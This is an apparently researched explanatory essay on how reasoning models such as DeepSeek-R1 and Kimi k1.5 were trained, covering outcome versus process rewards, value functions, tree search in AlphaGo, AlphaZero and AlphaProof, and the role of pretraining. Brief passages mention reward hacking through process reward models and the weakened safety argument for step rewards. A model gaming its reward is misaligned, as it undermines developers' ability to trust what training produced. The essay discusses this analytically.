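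The report gives no numbers for these attempts, including the size of the model and how much worse the results were. It also doesn't explain where the step labels came from or how the scores entered the reward. DeepSeek cautions that its failure "does not imply that these approaches are incapable" of producing good reasoning models. It describes the attempts as early, and it began the project with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully with reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek tested PRMs on those models, the weak base model could explain part of the failure.

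### Does a value function punish useful mistakes?

In *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot hypothesized that value functions cause a different problem. Suppose a model has written part of a solution and can continue with either a correct step or a mistaken one. Even a perfect value function would rate the mistaken step lower, so training would discourage it. But Moonshot wants the model to make some mistakes and recover from them, because that is how it learns trial and error. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that goes wrong and recovers still gets full credit.

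The cookie problem can test this. Suppose the model opens with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" half the time and reaches 6 in 90% of those attempts. The other half of the time it opens with "4 × 12 = 48", which counts one dozen per batch instead of two, but it corrects the mistake and reaches 6 in 30% of those attempts. Overall it succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows the opening step's weight under each method. With an outcome reward, the weight is the final reward minus 0.6. With an exact value function, it is the chance of success after the step minus 0.6.

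| Attempt | How often | Weight of the opening step, outcome reward | Weight of the opening step, exact value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen, right answer | 45% | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 8 dozen, wrong answer | 5% | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 48, recovers, right answer | 15% | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 48, wrong answer | 35% | −0.6 | −0.3 |

In the third row, the case Moonshot has in mind, the outcome reward encourages the mistaken step, while the value function discourages it. But the outcome reward discourages the same step in the fourth row, which is more common. Its average weight for "48" is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.3, the same as the value function's. Outcome rewards therefore discourage the mistake just as much on average, but with more noise.

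The value function doesn't hinder the recovery either. Suppose that writing "each batch holds two dozen" always leads to the right answer and omitting it never does. After "48" the chance of success is 0.3, so the value function gives 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 for writing the correction and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for omitting it. The outcome reward gives +0.4 and −0.6. The difference is 1.0 in both cases, and on average only the difference matters.

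The result is general. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the model takes step a after the text s, and R the final reward. The update averages

∇ log p(a|s) · (R − b)

where b is any number that doesn't depend on a. For a given step, averaging over everything the model might write next turns R into the chance of success after that step, which is what an exact value function supplies. The b contributes nothing, because the probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1 and their changes therefore add up to 0. So the two methods have the same expected update for every parameter, including whatever the model carries over from one problem to another. (Moonshot's own rule differs slightly because it samples from the previous round's model, but its argument doesn't rely on that.)

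Moonshot's argument therefore works only if the value function is wrong, which is plausible. Suppose the value function learned its estimates when the model recovered from "48" only 5% of the time, and the model now recovers 30% of the time. If training relies on the outdated estimate, the step gets 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55 instead of −0.3. The model then stops making the mistake sooner and has fewer chances to practise the correction. An inaccurate value function would also explain why PPO did badly in DeepSeek's comparison when it relied heavily on its value function.

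The argument works better against PRMs, although Moonshot doesn't apply it to them. A PRM would mark "4 × 12 = 48" as a mistake however good the model is at recovering. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, everything after the first mistake also counts as incorrect, including any correction. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake, so their PRM wasn't trained to recognise a good correction. If a developer used such scores as the main reward, a solution that went wrong and recovered would do about as badly as one that never recovered, which would penalise the backtracking that o1 and R1 are known for.

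### Labels without people

Researchers tried to avoid paying for human labels by estimating the labels automatically. The usual method, which Math-Shepherd popularised, has a model complete a partial solution several times and marks its last step as correct if enough completions reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this method at Alibaba in the same month that DeepSeek published R1. They generated six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 questions, ran eight completions from each step, and counted a step as correct if at least one completion reached the known answer.

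This method measures whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, rather than whether the step is correct. If a model recovers from the mistaken step "4 × 12 = 48" in 30% of attempts, at least one of eight completions will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and the method will label the step correct. A PRM trained on such labels is closer to a value function.

The researchers compared PRMs trained on three kinds of labels. They had each PRM choose among eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks. They also gave it solutions in which it had to find the first mistake or recognise that there was none, and scored it from 0 to 100:

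| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy when choosing among 8 solutions | Finding mistakes, grade-school problems | Finding mistakes, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Finding mistakes, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

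Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, especially on hard problems, even though there were many fewer of them. This supports DeepSeek's complaint about automatic labels, which were worst on the kind of problem R1 trained on.

The ranking is reversed when the PRMs choose among solutions, and none of them beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that re-ranking checks only the final answer, so a PRM can do well even if it gives high scores to faulty reasoning. Many existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the last line of a solution, which suggests that they had come to score mainly the answer. Success at re-ranking, the main evidence for PRMs in 2023, is therefore a poor measure of how well a PRM scores steps.

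Filtering can improve automatic labels. The Alibaba team kept only the solutions where the labels from completions and the labels from a language model put the mistake in the same place. The remaining 40% of the data worked about as well as the full set with the language model's labels.

### Step scores from final answers

Other researchers gave up on step labels altogether. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that a model trained only to tell right solutions from wrong ones can produce step scores as a by-product, if its score has the form

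β · log( p(solution) / p_ref(solution) )

Here p is the probability that the trained model gives to the solution, p_ref is the probability under a reference copy, and β is a constant. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token gets its own share of the score. Suppose β is 1. If training raised the probability of "8 dozen" from 0.4 to 0.6, that step scores log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. If it lowered the probability of "48" from 0.2 to 0.1, that step scores −0.69. *AgentRM* (2025) describes such a score as the change in the expected final reward from one step to the next. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no further improvement, so the labels provided no useful information beyond what the final answers already contained.

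*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), published within weeks of R1, introduced PRIME, a training method based on this idea. After each batch of solutions, PRIME updates the scoring model on whether the final answers were right, then adds the step scores to the ordinary outcome reward. This addresses two of DeepSeek's objections, because the method needs no step labels and the scoring model is updated as the solver changes. It also needs no definition of a step, since every token has a score.

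PRIME improved a 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 15.1% on several reasoning benchmarks, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. That gain includes the effect of the outcome reward, so it doesn't show how much the step scores added. It does show that step scores can be part of successful reinforcement learning, at least on a small model. However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that such scores may transfer less well to new kinds of problems than those of an ordinary reward model, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of the wording.

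### How much do step rewards help in theory?

Lightman and colleagues thought that feedback on each step carries more information than feedback on the outcome. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes the comparison by defining process supervision as showing the learner a reward r₁, r₂, …, r_H for each of H steps, and outcome supervision as showing it only their sum. The paper's main theorem is that learning from outcomes requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in H, as long as the data cover the kinds of steps a good solution would take.

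The theorem rules out an exponential gap, which one might fear when a single reward covers thousands of decisions, but the gap could still be large in practice. If the factor were simply H, a solution with 100 steps could need 100 times as much data. The condition about the data is also demanding, because a model that never solves a problem has no good solutions to learn from. The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Human judgments of each step's correctness may not add up this way, so the theorem doesn't directly cover PRMs like those OpenAI trained.

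Robotics has a clearer example of step rewards that speed up learning without changing its goal. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) trained a model to distinguish the actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones, and rewarded a robot for actions typical of success. They proved that in a deterministic environment, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the original one. In tests, pretrained robot controllers learned roughly twice as fast with this reward. Writing text is also deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. But the proof relies on counting how often each situation led to success, and a language model seldom produces the same long text twice.

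By 2026 interest in step-level credit had grown, mostly because of agents, which use tools over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 56 methods for assigning credit, including 21 for reasoning and 31 involving agents. Zhang considers giving every token the same weight crude but workable for shorter solutions. In one software-engineering test, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent fails because of one bad tool call on turn 3, an outcome reward penalizes all the correct steps equally. Zhang also cautions that PRMs and value functions only predict how much a step mattered, unless someone checks their scores by changing the step and observing the result.

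Some of the new methods divide up credit without judging steps. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a token can't have made much difference if the model was almost certain to write it. In the cookie problem, the model could write either "4 × 2" or "4 × 12", but it is almost certain to write "=" next. When they trained a model only on tokens from correct solutions, training on the predictable tokens took 5.5 times as many training steps to reach the same AIME accuracy as training on the uncertain ones. They therefore keep GRPO's outcome reward but shift more of each solution's weight to its uncertain tokens.

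Others still rely mainly on the answer checker and use step scores as a supplement. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes process supervision is useful and treats the main problem as how to add it to GRPO without losing the reliability of checked answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM brings back the kind of reward hacking that answer checkers had removed, and replaces the PRM with a program that checks each step against fixed rules. This requires steps to have a formal structure, which ordinary reasoning in words doesn't have.

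Outcome rewards can even train a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, thinks about it, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction, but correctly identifying bad steps makes the prediction more accurate, so training reinforces it. This is similar to the 2022 finding about verifiers, and it weakens the assumption that developers need step labels to train a model to judge steps.

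### In principle, at that scale, or in that form?

Step rewards are sound in principle. An exact value function gives the same average update as outcome rewards with less noise, and PRIME shows that approximate step scores can be part of successful training. We can't tell from what DeepSeek published whether step rewards failed because of R1's scale, since DeepSeek gives no results from its tests and may have run them on smaller models.

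The best explanation for why step rewards dropped out is the form they took. DeepSeek's objections apply to a separate model that learns from labelled steps, judges correctness and gradually falls behind the solver. The later methods each change at least one of these features, and nearly all of them keep the final answer as the main source of reward. Step rewards also had strong competition, because rewarding the final answer was easy and already worked well where there were reliable answer keys.

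The change of form weakens the original safety argument. Uesato and colleagues point out that rating a step by its results amounts to outcome feedback. The same is true of labels from completions and of PRIME's scores, because both favour steps that tend to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of them. A developer can therefore use "process rewards" without getting the protection against manipulation, or the readable reasoning, that early researchers hoped for.

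Uesato and colleagues had also recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their models to reason on questions with checkable answers and left out proofs. Their success with outcome rewards is what one would expect from that advice, but it doesn't show how well step rewards would work on the questions they excluded.

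## What did research on game-playing programs contribute?

DeepMind's Go programs from 2016 and 2017 searched ahead through a tree of possible moves and learned from who won the game. R1 and k1.5 learned to reason from results in much the same way, with right and wrong answers in place of wins and losses, although learning from results is an older idea than AlphaGo. Neither recipe uses tree search. DeepSeek tried it and struggled to make the model keep improving, while Moonshot argued that a model can learn to search within its own chain of thought. Tree search has since worked well for formal proofs, and it has helped small models with ordinary mathematics.

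### How AlphaZero learns

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) explains how AlphaGo avoided searching most of them. A policy network selected promising moves in each position. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could judge a line of play without following it to the end.

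AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both of these later programs use a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value, which is the expected result of the game.

Before each move, the program improves on the network's suggestions with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing each move along the way. The program takes the move with the highest

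Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
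|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The next simulation tries move B because the search has already examined A thoroughly, even though A has the better average so far. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the average of every move that led there. The search gradually concentrates on moves that keep doing well. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than the network did.

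After the game, the program trains the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first part pulls the network's value v towards the result, and the second pulls its move probabilities p towards those from the search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains why this leads to steady progress: games played with search are slightly better than the games already in the training data, so the data keeps improving. A stronger network also makes the next searches stronger.

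Search remains important after training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network also makes the search far more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

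### An expert and an apprentice

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the general form of this loop and calls it expert iteration. A slow expert finds good moves, a fast apprentice learns to imitate them, and the apprentice then helps the expert find better ones. In AlphaZero, the expert is the tree search and the apprentice is the network. The paper tests the idea on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against an unguided one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original unguided search.

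How fast the apprentice learns depends on how much better the expert is and how closely the apprentice can match it. This helps to explain how a language model can improve without tree search. Suppose a model solves a question in a quarter of its attempts. Self-training keeps only the correct attempts, so the model and the answer checker together make a much better expert than the model alone. The checker serves the same purpose as tree search in Go. Games researchers had also tried expert iteration without a search tree, in *Policy Gradient Search* (2019).

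### DeepSeek's attempt to copy AlphaGo

DeepSeek tried the version with tree search early in its work on R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags, so that the search could treat each step somewhat like a move. It then used tree search, guided by a pretrained value model, to look for answers to a collection of questions. DeepSeek trained both the reasoning model and the value model on the questions and resulting answers, then repeated the process.

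One obstacle was the number of possible texts. A model with only two options at each of 10,000 tokens could write 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different texts, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, compared with roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because many of the texts would be paraphrases of one another, and a search over whole steps has far fewer branches. With five options for each of 50 steps, there are only about 10³⁵ solutions. The harder problem is getting the right options into the tree, because a language model has to write them itself. In Go, the rules determine every legal move, and AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the top of the tree so that the search may try any of them.

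DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, and found that the model could get stuck in local optima, solutions that look better than the nearby alternatives but aren't the best available. Suppose the key idea for a problem appears in 2% of the model's attempts at the next step, and the search allows five attempts. The search will miss the idea about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), and searching deeper from those five attempts is unlikely to make up for it.

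The other obstacle was the value model. It guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search finds. DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train a value model that could judge fine-grained steps, which made it hard for the reasoning model to improve from round to round. In DeepSeek's view, AlphaGo's success depended on a value model that made the program progressively stronger, which DeepSeek couldn't reproduce with text.

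The computation required probably made both problems worse. A simulation in AlphaGo Zero needs one evaluation of the network, whereas adding a 100-token step to a solution needs 100 evaluations of a much larger network. A developer can therefore run far fewer simulations per step, so the tree contains fewer options and errors in the value model have less chance to average out.

DeepSeek had difficulty using search for training. It found that search with a pretrained value model could still improve performance at answer time, but it gives no figures. It also suggests that tree search could complement R1, whose chain of thought sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems with a single sample, and at least one of 64 samples is right on 90.0% of them. Majority voting already scores 86.7%, so a better way of exploring or choosing among solutions could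 add only a few more points unless it found solutions that all 64 samples had missed.

### A search tree written out as text

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* gives a reason why a separate search might be unnecessary. As the paper describes it, a conventional search keeps a tree of partial solutions. A critic scores each one, and a planning algorithm uses the solutions and scores so far to choose what to extend next. But the partial solutions and the critic's feedback can both be written as text, so the whole history of the search can be one long text, with the planner's decision as the next piece. Language models continue text, so a developer could train one to do the planner's job.

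In the cookie problem, a tree search might open one branch with "4 × 12 = 48" and another with "4 × 2 = 8 dozen". The critic gives the first a low score, and the planner moves to the second. A chain of thought can contain the same search: "4 × 12 = 48. But each batch is two dozen, so that's too few. Go back: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6." The model evaluates its first step in the second sentence, as the critic does, and switches to another at "Go back", as the planner does.

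Moonshot expected several advantages from this. The model writes one continuous text, so answering a question doesn't require running many branches in parallel. Failed attempts stay in the text, so the model can learn from them. A longer text also allows more search steps, much as a Go program can run more simulations when it has more time. Moonshot raised the limit on text length to 128,000 tokens during reinforcement learning and saw performance continue to improve. That result fits the argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that hard problems need long calculations.

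By this argument, search has a sound purpose, which is to use computation to try alternatives and judge them. DeepSeek similarly describes its training as encouraging "in-context search abilities". It also reports that majority voting among 64 samples raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples can't build on one another, while a reasoning model can notice a mistake and try something else. R1 also varies how much computation it uses, from fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple contest problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

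R1 and k1.5, however, don't use explicit search. AlphaZero's selection formula gives neglected moves a growing bonus, so the search eventually returns to them. Nothing forces a chain of thought to return to a neglected idea, which may be one reason R1 gets trapped. The outcome reward doesn't require search, since a solution that goes straight to the right answer earns just as much. Liu and colleagues also found with R1-Zero that text that looks like backtracking may not make the answer more accurate. k1.5 therefore shows that a developer can leave out explicit search, but not that the model has learned to search as thoroughly itself.

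### Learning from the final result

The game-playing programs also showed how far a system can get by learning from final results at scale. The closest precedent for R1-Zero is a stage in the training of the 2016 AlphaGo that used no tree search. DeepMind had already trained a policy network to predict human moves. In this stage, the network played against earlier versions of itself, and each update made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost.

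| | AlphaGo's policy network | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Predicting human moves | Predicting text, mostly by humans |
| One attempt | A game | A solution |
| Main reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Reward for intermediate steps | None | None |
| Tree search during this stage | None | None |

The reinforced network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated humans. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi, according to Silver and colleagues.

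Silver and colleagues argued that human examples may limit a system's performance, and AlphaGo Zero needed less than a day of training to beat an otherwise identical program trained on human games. DeepSeek gave much the same reason for training R1-Zero without worked solutions, and the name "Zero" looks like a reference to the Go program. R1-Zero, however, began with a base model full of human knowledge, so in that respect it is closer to the original AlphaGo. When DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, it dropped the search-free stage and trained the network on search results instead, so the recipes return to a part of AlphaGo that its developers had dropped.

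But learning from final results is much older than AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues cite Arthur Samuel's 1967 work on checkers, Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on learning to predict outcomes, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which had taught itself to play backgammon at master level by 1994. AlphaGo's search-free training stage uses a form of REINFORCE, a general algorithm for training neural networks that Ronald Williams published in 1992. DeepSeek and Moonshot would therefore have had the mathematics they needed even if DeepMind had never worked on Go.

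Several of these older systems also played games, so the objection weakens the case for AlphaGo more than the case for games research as a whole. AlphaGo added evidence that the method, with deep networks and a great deal of computation, could take a system well beyond its human examples. Such evidence can influence what researchers attempt, and some of the people behind o1, including Noam Brown, came from games research. But this kind of influence is harder to trace than the reuse of a technique. The recipes clearly descend from reinforcement learning, and the Go results probably made their developers more ambitious, but we can't trace any technique in the recipes to the Go programs alone.

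### Where tree search has worked since

Tree search has worked best in the kind of mathematics that most resembles a board game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof adapts the AlphaZero loop. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search tries them. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so training favors short proofs.

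Lean removes much of the difficulty that DeepSeek faced. It rejects invalid steps immediately, and a proof that passes is certain to be correct. The set of possible tactics is still open-ended, so AlphaProof samples from it, and samples more along the critical paths. AlphaProof also lacks the endless supply of new positions that a game provides. The researchers therefore had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even mistranslated statements were useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them.

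Two months before o1 appeared, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. The computation took days, far longer than the contestants had.

In later tests, increasing the search from two minutes to 12 hours of processor time per problem raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 percentage points, both on past olympiads and on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Training on variations of the problem at hand added another 15 points. Hubert and colleagues also found that the network needed less search as training went on. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of the olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions couldn't solve as many even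 with far more simulations. DeepSeek and Moonshot left proofs out of their reasoning training.

Tree search can also work for ordinary mathematics. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as R1, describes a Microsoft system that ran four rounds of search and retraining on 747,000 problems. The system deals with both of DeepSeek's obstacles. The model writes each step in words and as Python code, and the search keeps only steps whose code runs, which removes many bad branches. A step then gains a point for each solution through it that ends in the right answer and loses a point for each that ends in a wrong one. If seven of ten solutions are right, the step's average is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

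Guan and colleagues found that these averages were too noisy to use as exact scores, even after many simulations, but could reliably separate good steps from bad ones. So they trained the scoring model only to rank steps. At each point in a solution, they took the two continuations with the highest averages and the two with the lowest, and trained the model to score the better pair higher. From the third round on, they used this model to help guide the search.

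The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, using 64 search attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the system solved 53.3% of the problems and o1-preview solved 44.6%. This is strong evidence that repeated search and retraining can work for language models, at least small ones. But the final scores combine better training with search at answer time, so they don't show how much the trained model could do without search. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions from the much larger R1, and it scored 55.5% on the same exam with a single sample and no search.

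Other researchers have added tree search to the kind of reinforcement learning that R1 used. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *TreeRL* that conventional tree search was less likely to produce a right answer than independent sampling with the same amount of computation. Conventional tree search writes one step at a time, which takes many rounds and is inefficient on the software that runs language models. Their alternative writes several complete solutions, finds the tokens where the model was most uncertain, and writes new endings from those points. Because the branches share their openings, generating 30 solutions takes about as much computation as generating 16 independent ones. The method judges how promising a step is by the share of its endings that reach a right answer, so it needs no trained value model.

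TreeRL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for training on independent samples. For a smaller model that had already learned from R1's long solutions, the advantage was only 1.3 points (65.8% compared with 64.5%). Some of the advantage may come from extra training computation, because TreeRL used the same amount of computation to generate text but trained on almost twice as many solutions per update.

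A later comparison was less favourable to TreeRL. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, tested it against GRPO and their own method, DATPO, on five sets of mathematics problems. DATPO creates more branches for harder questions. It also starts them at uncertain sentences, because the most uncertain tokens tend to cluster in one part of a solution, and it gives extra weight to successful branches that differ from their neighbours. The table shows how often a single attempt was right, and how often at least one of 8 or 64 attempts was:

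| Training method | 3-billion model, single attempt | 3-billion model, at least one right | 4-billion model, single attempt | 4-billion model, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.7% | 48.2% | 30.1% | 58.3% |
| TreeRL | 21.7% | 46.1% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| DATPO | 22.4% | 54.9% | 31.3% | 60.4% |

TreeRL was slightly better than GRPO on single attempts but worse at finding at least one right answer over multiple attempts. DATPO's advantage was also small on single attempts but grew when the model had many tries. DATPO seems to help mainly by preserving a wider range of approaches, which ordinary outcome rewards tend to narrow.

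DeepMind had seen a similar narrowing in 2016. AlphaGo's policy network played better after reinforcement learning, but the network trained only to imitate humans was better at guiding the tree search. Silver and colleagues thought this was because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. DATPO uses branching to counteract this narrowing during training, but it keeps the outcome reward and has neither AlphaZero's selection formula nor a trained value network.

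## How much of the result came from pretraining and engineering?

Reinforcement learning worked for DeepSeek and Moonshot largely because their base models could already solve some hard problems some of the time. DeepSeek saw no meaningful gains with its first two small models and large gains with bigger ones. Engineering then made it practical to train on very long solutions. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The best-controlled experiments suggest it can do either, depending on what the model learned in pretraining.

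### Why the first small models failed

DeepSeek started with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, both models' solutions grew longer during training but became repetitive, and the longer solutions did not raise their AIME scores. DeepSeek then tried models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and all three improved substantially. DeepSeek advises other researchers to use large models when they test reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning.

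Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 update steps. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, while the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B solved 7.9%. On the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The base model came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have learned to reason from o1's answers.

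DeepSeek doesn't explain why this run worked when the earlier 7-billion run failed. The most likely reason is that the base models were different. DeepSeek doesn't name the first one, but a model with specialized mathematical pretraining would probably have found more right answers to learn from. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 solutions contain no right answer, compared with only 19% if it solves the question 10% of the time.

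Training length may also have mattered. R1-Zero began to write "wait" frequently only after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doesn't say how long the failed runs lasted. The two results may also be closer than they look, since 22.3% is only about three problems on a 15-question exam. DeepSeek compares the trained model with the instruction-tuned version, not with the base model, so we don't know how much of the 22.3% came from reinforcement learning.

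### Learning by trial or from R1

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could match R1 through the same kind of training. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. Separately, it fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called *distillation*.

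| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, single sample | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The 32-billion-parameter model was evidently large enough to solve 72.6% of the AIME problems, but it didn't reach that score through its own trial and error. It needed to learn from better solutions found by a larger model. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical way to train small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

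Distillation still relied on reinforcement learning, because most of the 800,000 examples came from a model that DeepSeek had trained with it. But distillation also shows how much the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can discover.

The distilled models also suggest that the quality of pretraining can matter as much as size. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B solved 69.7% of the AIME problems, and its version of Llama-3.3-70B, which has five times as many parameters, solved 70.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model had already gone through instruction tuning and DeepSeek used a different learning rate for it.

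### What the base models already knew

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and added no text written by models. But it also found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. None of the text is from after July 2024, so these answers must have come from models older than o1.

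DeepSeek also acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and with it a "significant volume of reasoning trace data". It believes this is why V3-Base could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. So R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on many worked solutions, although DeepSeek gave R1-Zero itself none to imitate.

Moonshot went further and deliberately prepared its base model for reasoning. *Kimi k1.5* describes a late stage of pretraining that used selected and synthetic data, particularly for reasoning and knowledge tasks. Another stage extended the length of text the model could process to 131,072 tokens.

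Researchers had known since 2022 that base models could reason better than their direct answers suggested. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps and solved more problems. Kojima and colleagues then showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without examples. Neither method changed the model's parameters, so the models must already have had the ability. Suzgun and colleagues found that the benefit grows with model size, which fits DeepSeek's experience with small models.

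Chain-of-thought prompting was thus a discovery about base models as well as a technique. The R1-Zero recipe uses a form of it, with a template instructing the model to write its reasoning before its answer. Without that instruction, there would be no reasoning for the reward to strengthen.

Reinforcement learning made some prompting techniques unnecessary. Researchers had designed prompts that made a model split a problem into parts or explore several approaches, and R1 learned to do such things without such prompts. Worked examples in the prompt make R1 perform worse, so DeepSeek advises users to describe only the problem and the desired format.

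### Making long solutions affordable

A model that writes tens of thousands of tokens per solution is slow to train. Suppose most solutions in a batch take 10,000 tokens and one takes 100,000. If the system waits for them all, most of its processors sit idle while the last solution finishes.

Moonshot addressed this with *partial rollouts*, which limit how many tokens the model can add to a solution in each round. With a limit of 20,000, the system saves the long solution when it reaches the limit, and the model continues it in the next round. The solution takes five rounds to finish, while the other processors work on new problems. One drawback is that different parts of the solution come from different versions of the model, but Moonshot can leave some segments out of the update. The system also detects repeated text and stops generating it early, which guards against the problem that DeepSeek's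 small models had.

Sampling and updating use different software, and Moonshot ran them in turn on the same processors. After an update, the training program clears its memory and passes the new parameters to the sampling program. This takes less than a minute, and the switch back takes about ten seconds. If each job had its own processors, one group would often be idle until the other finished.

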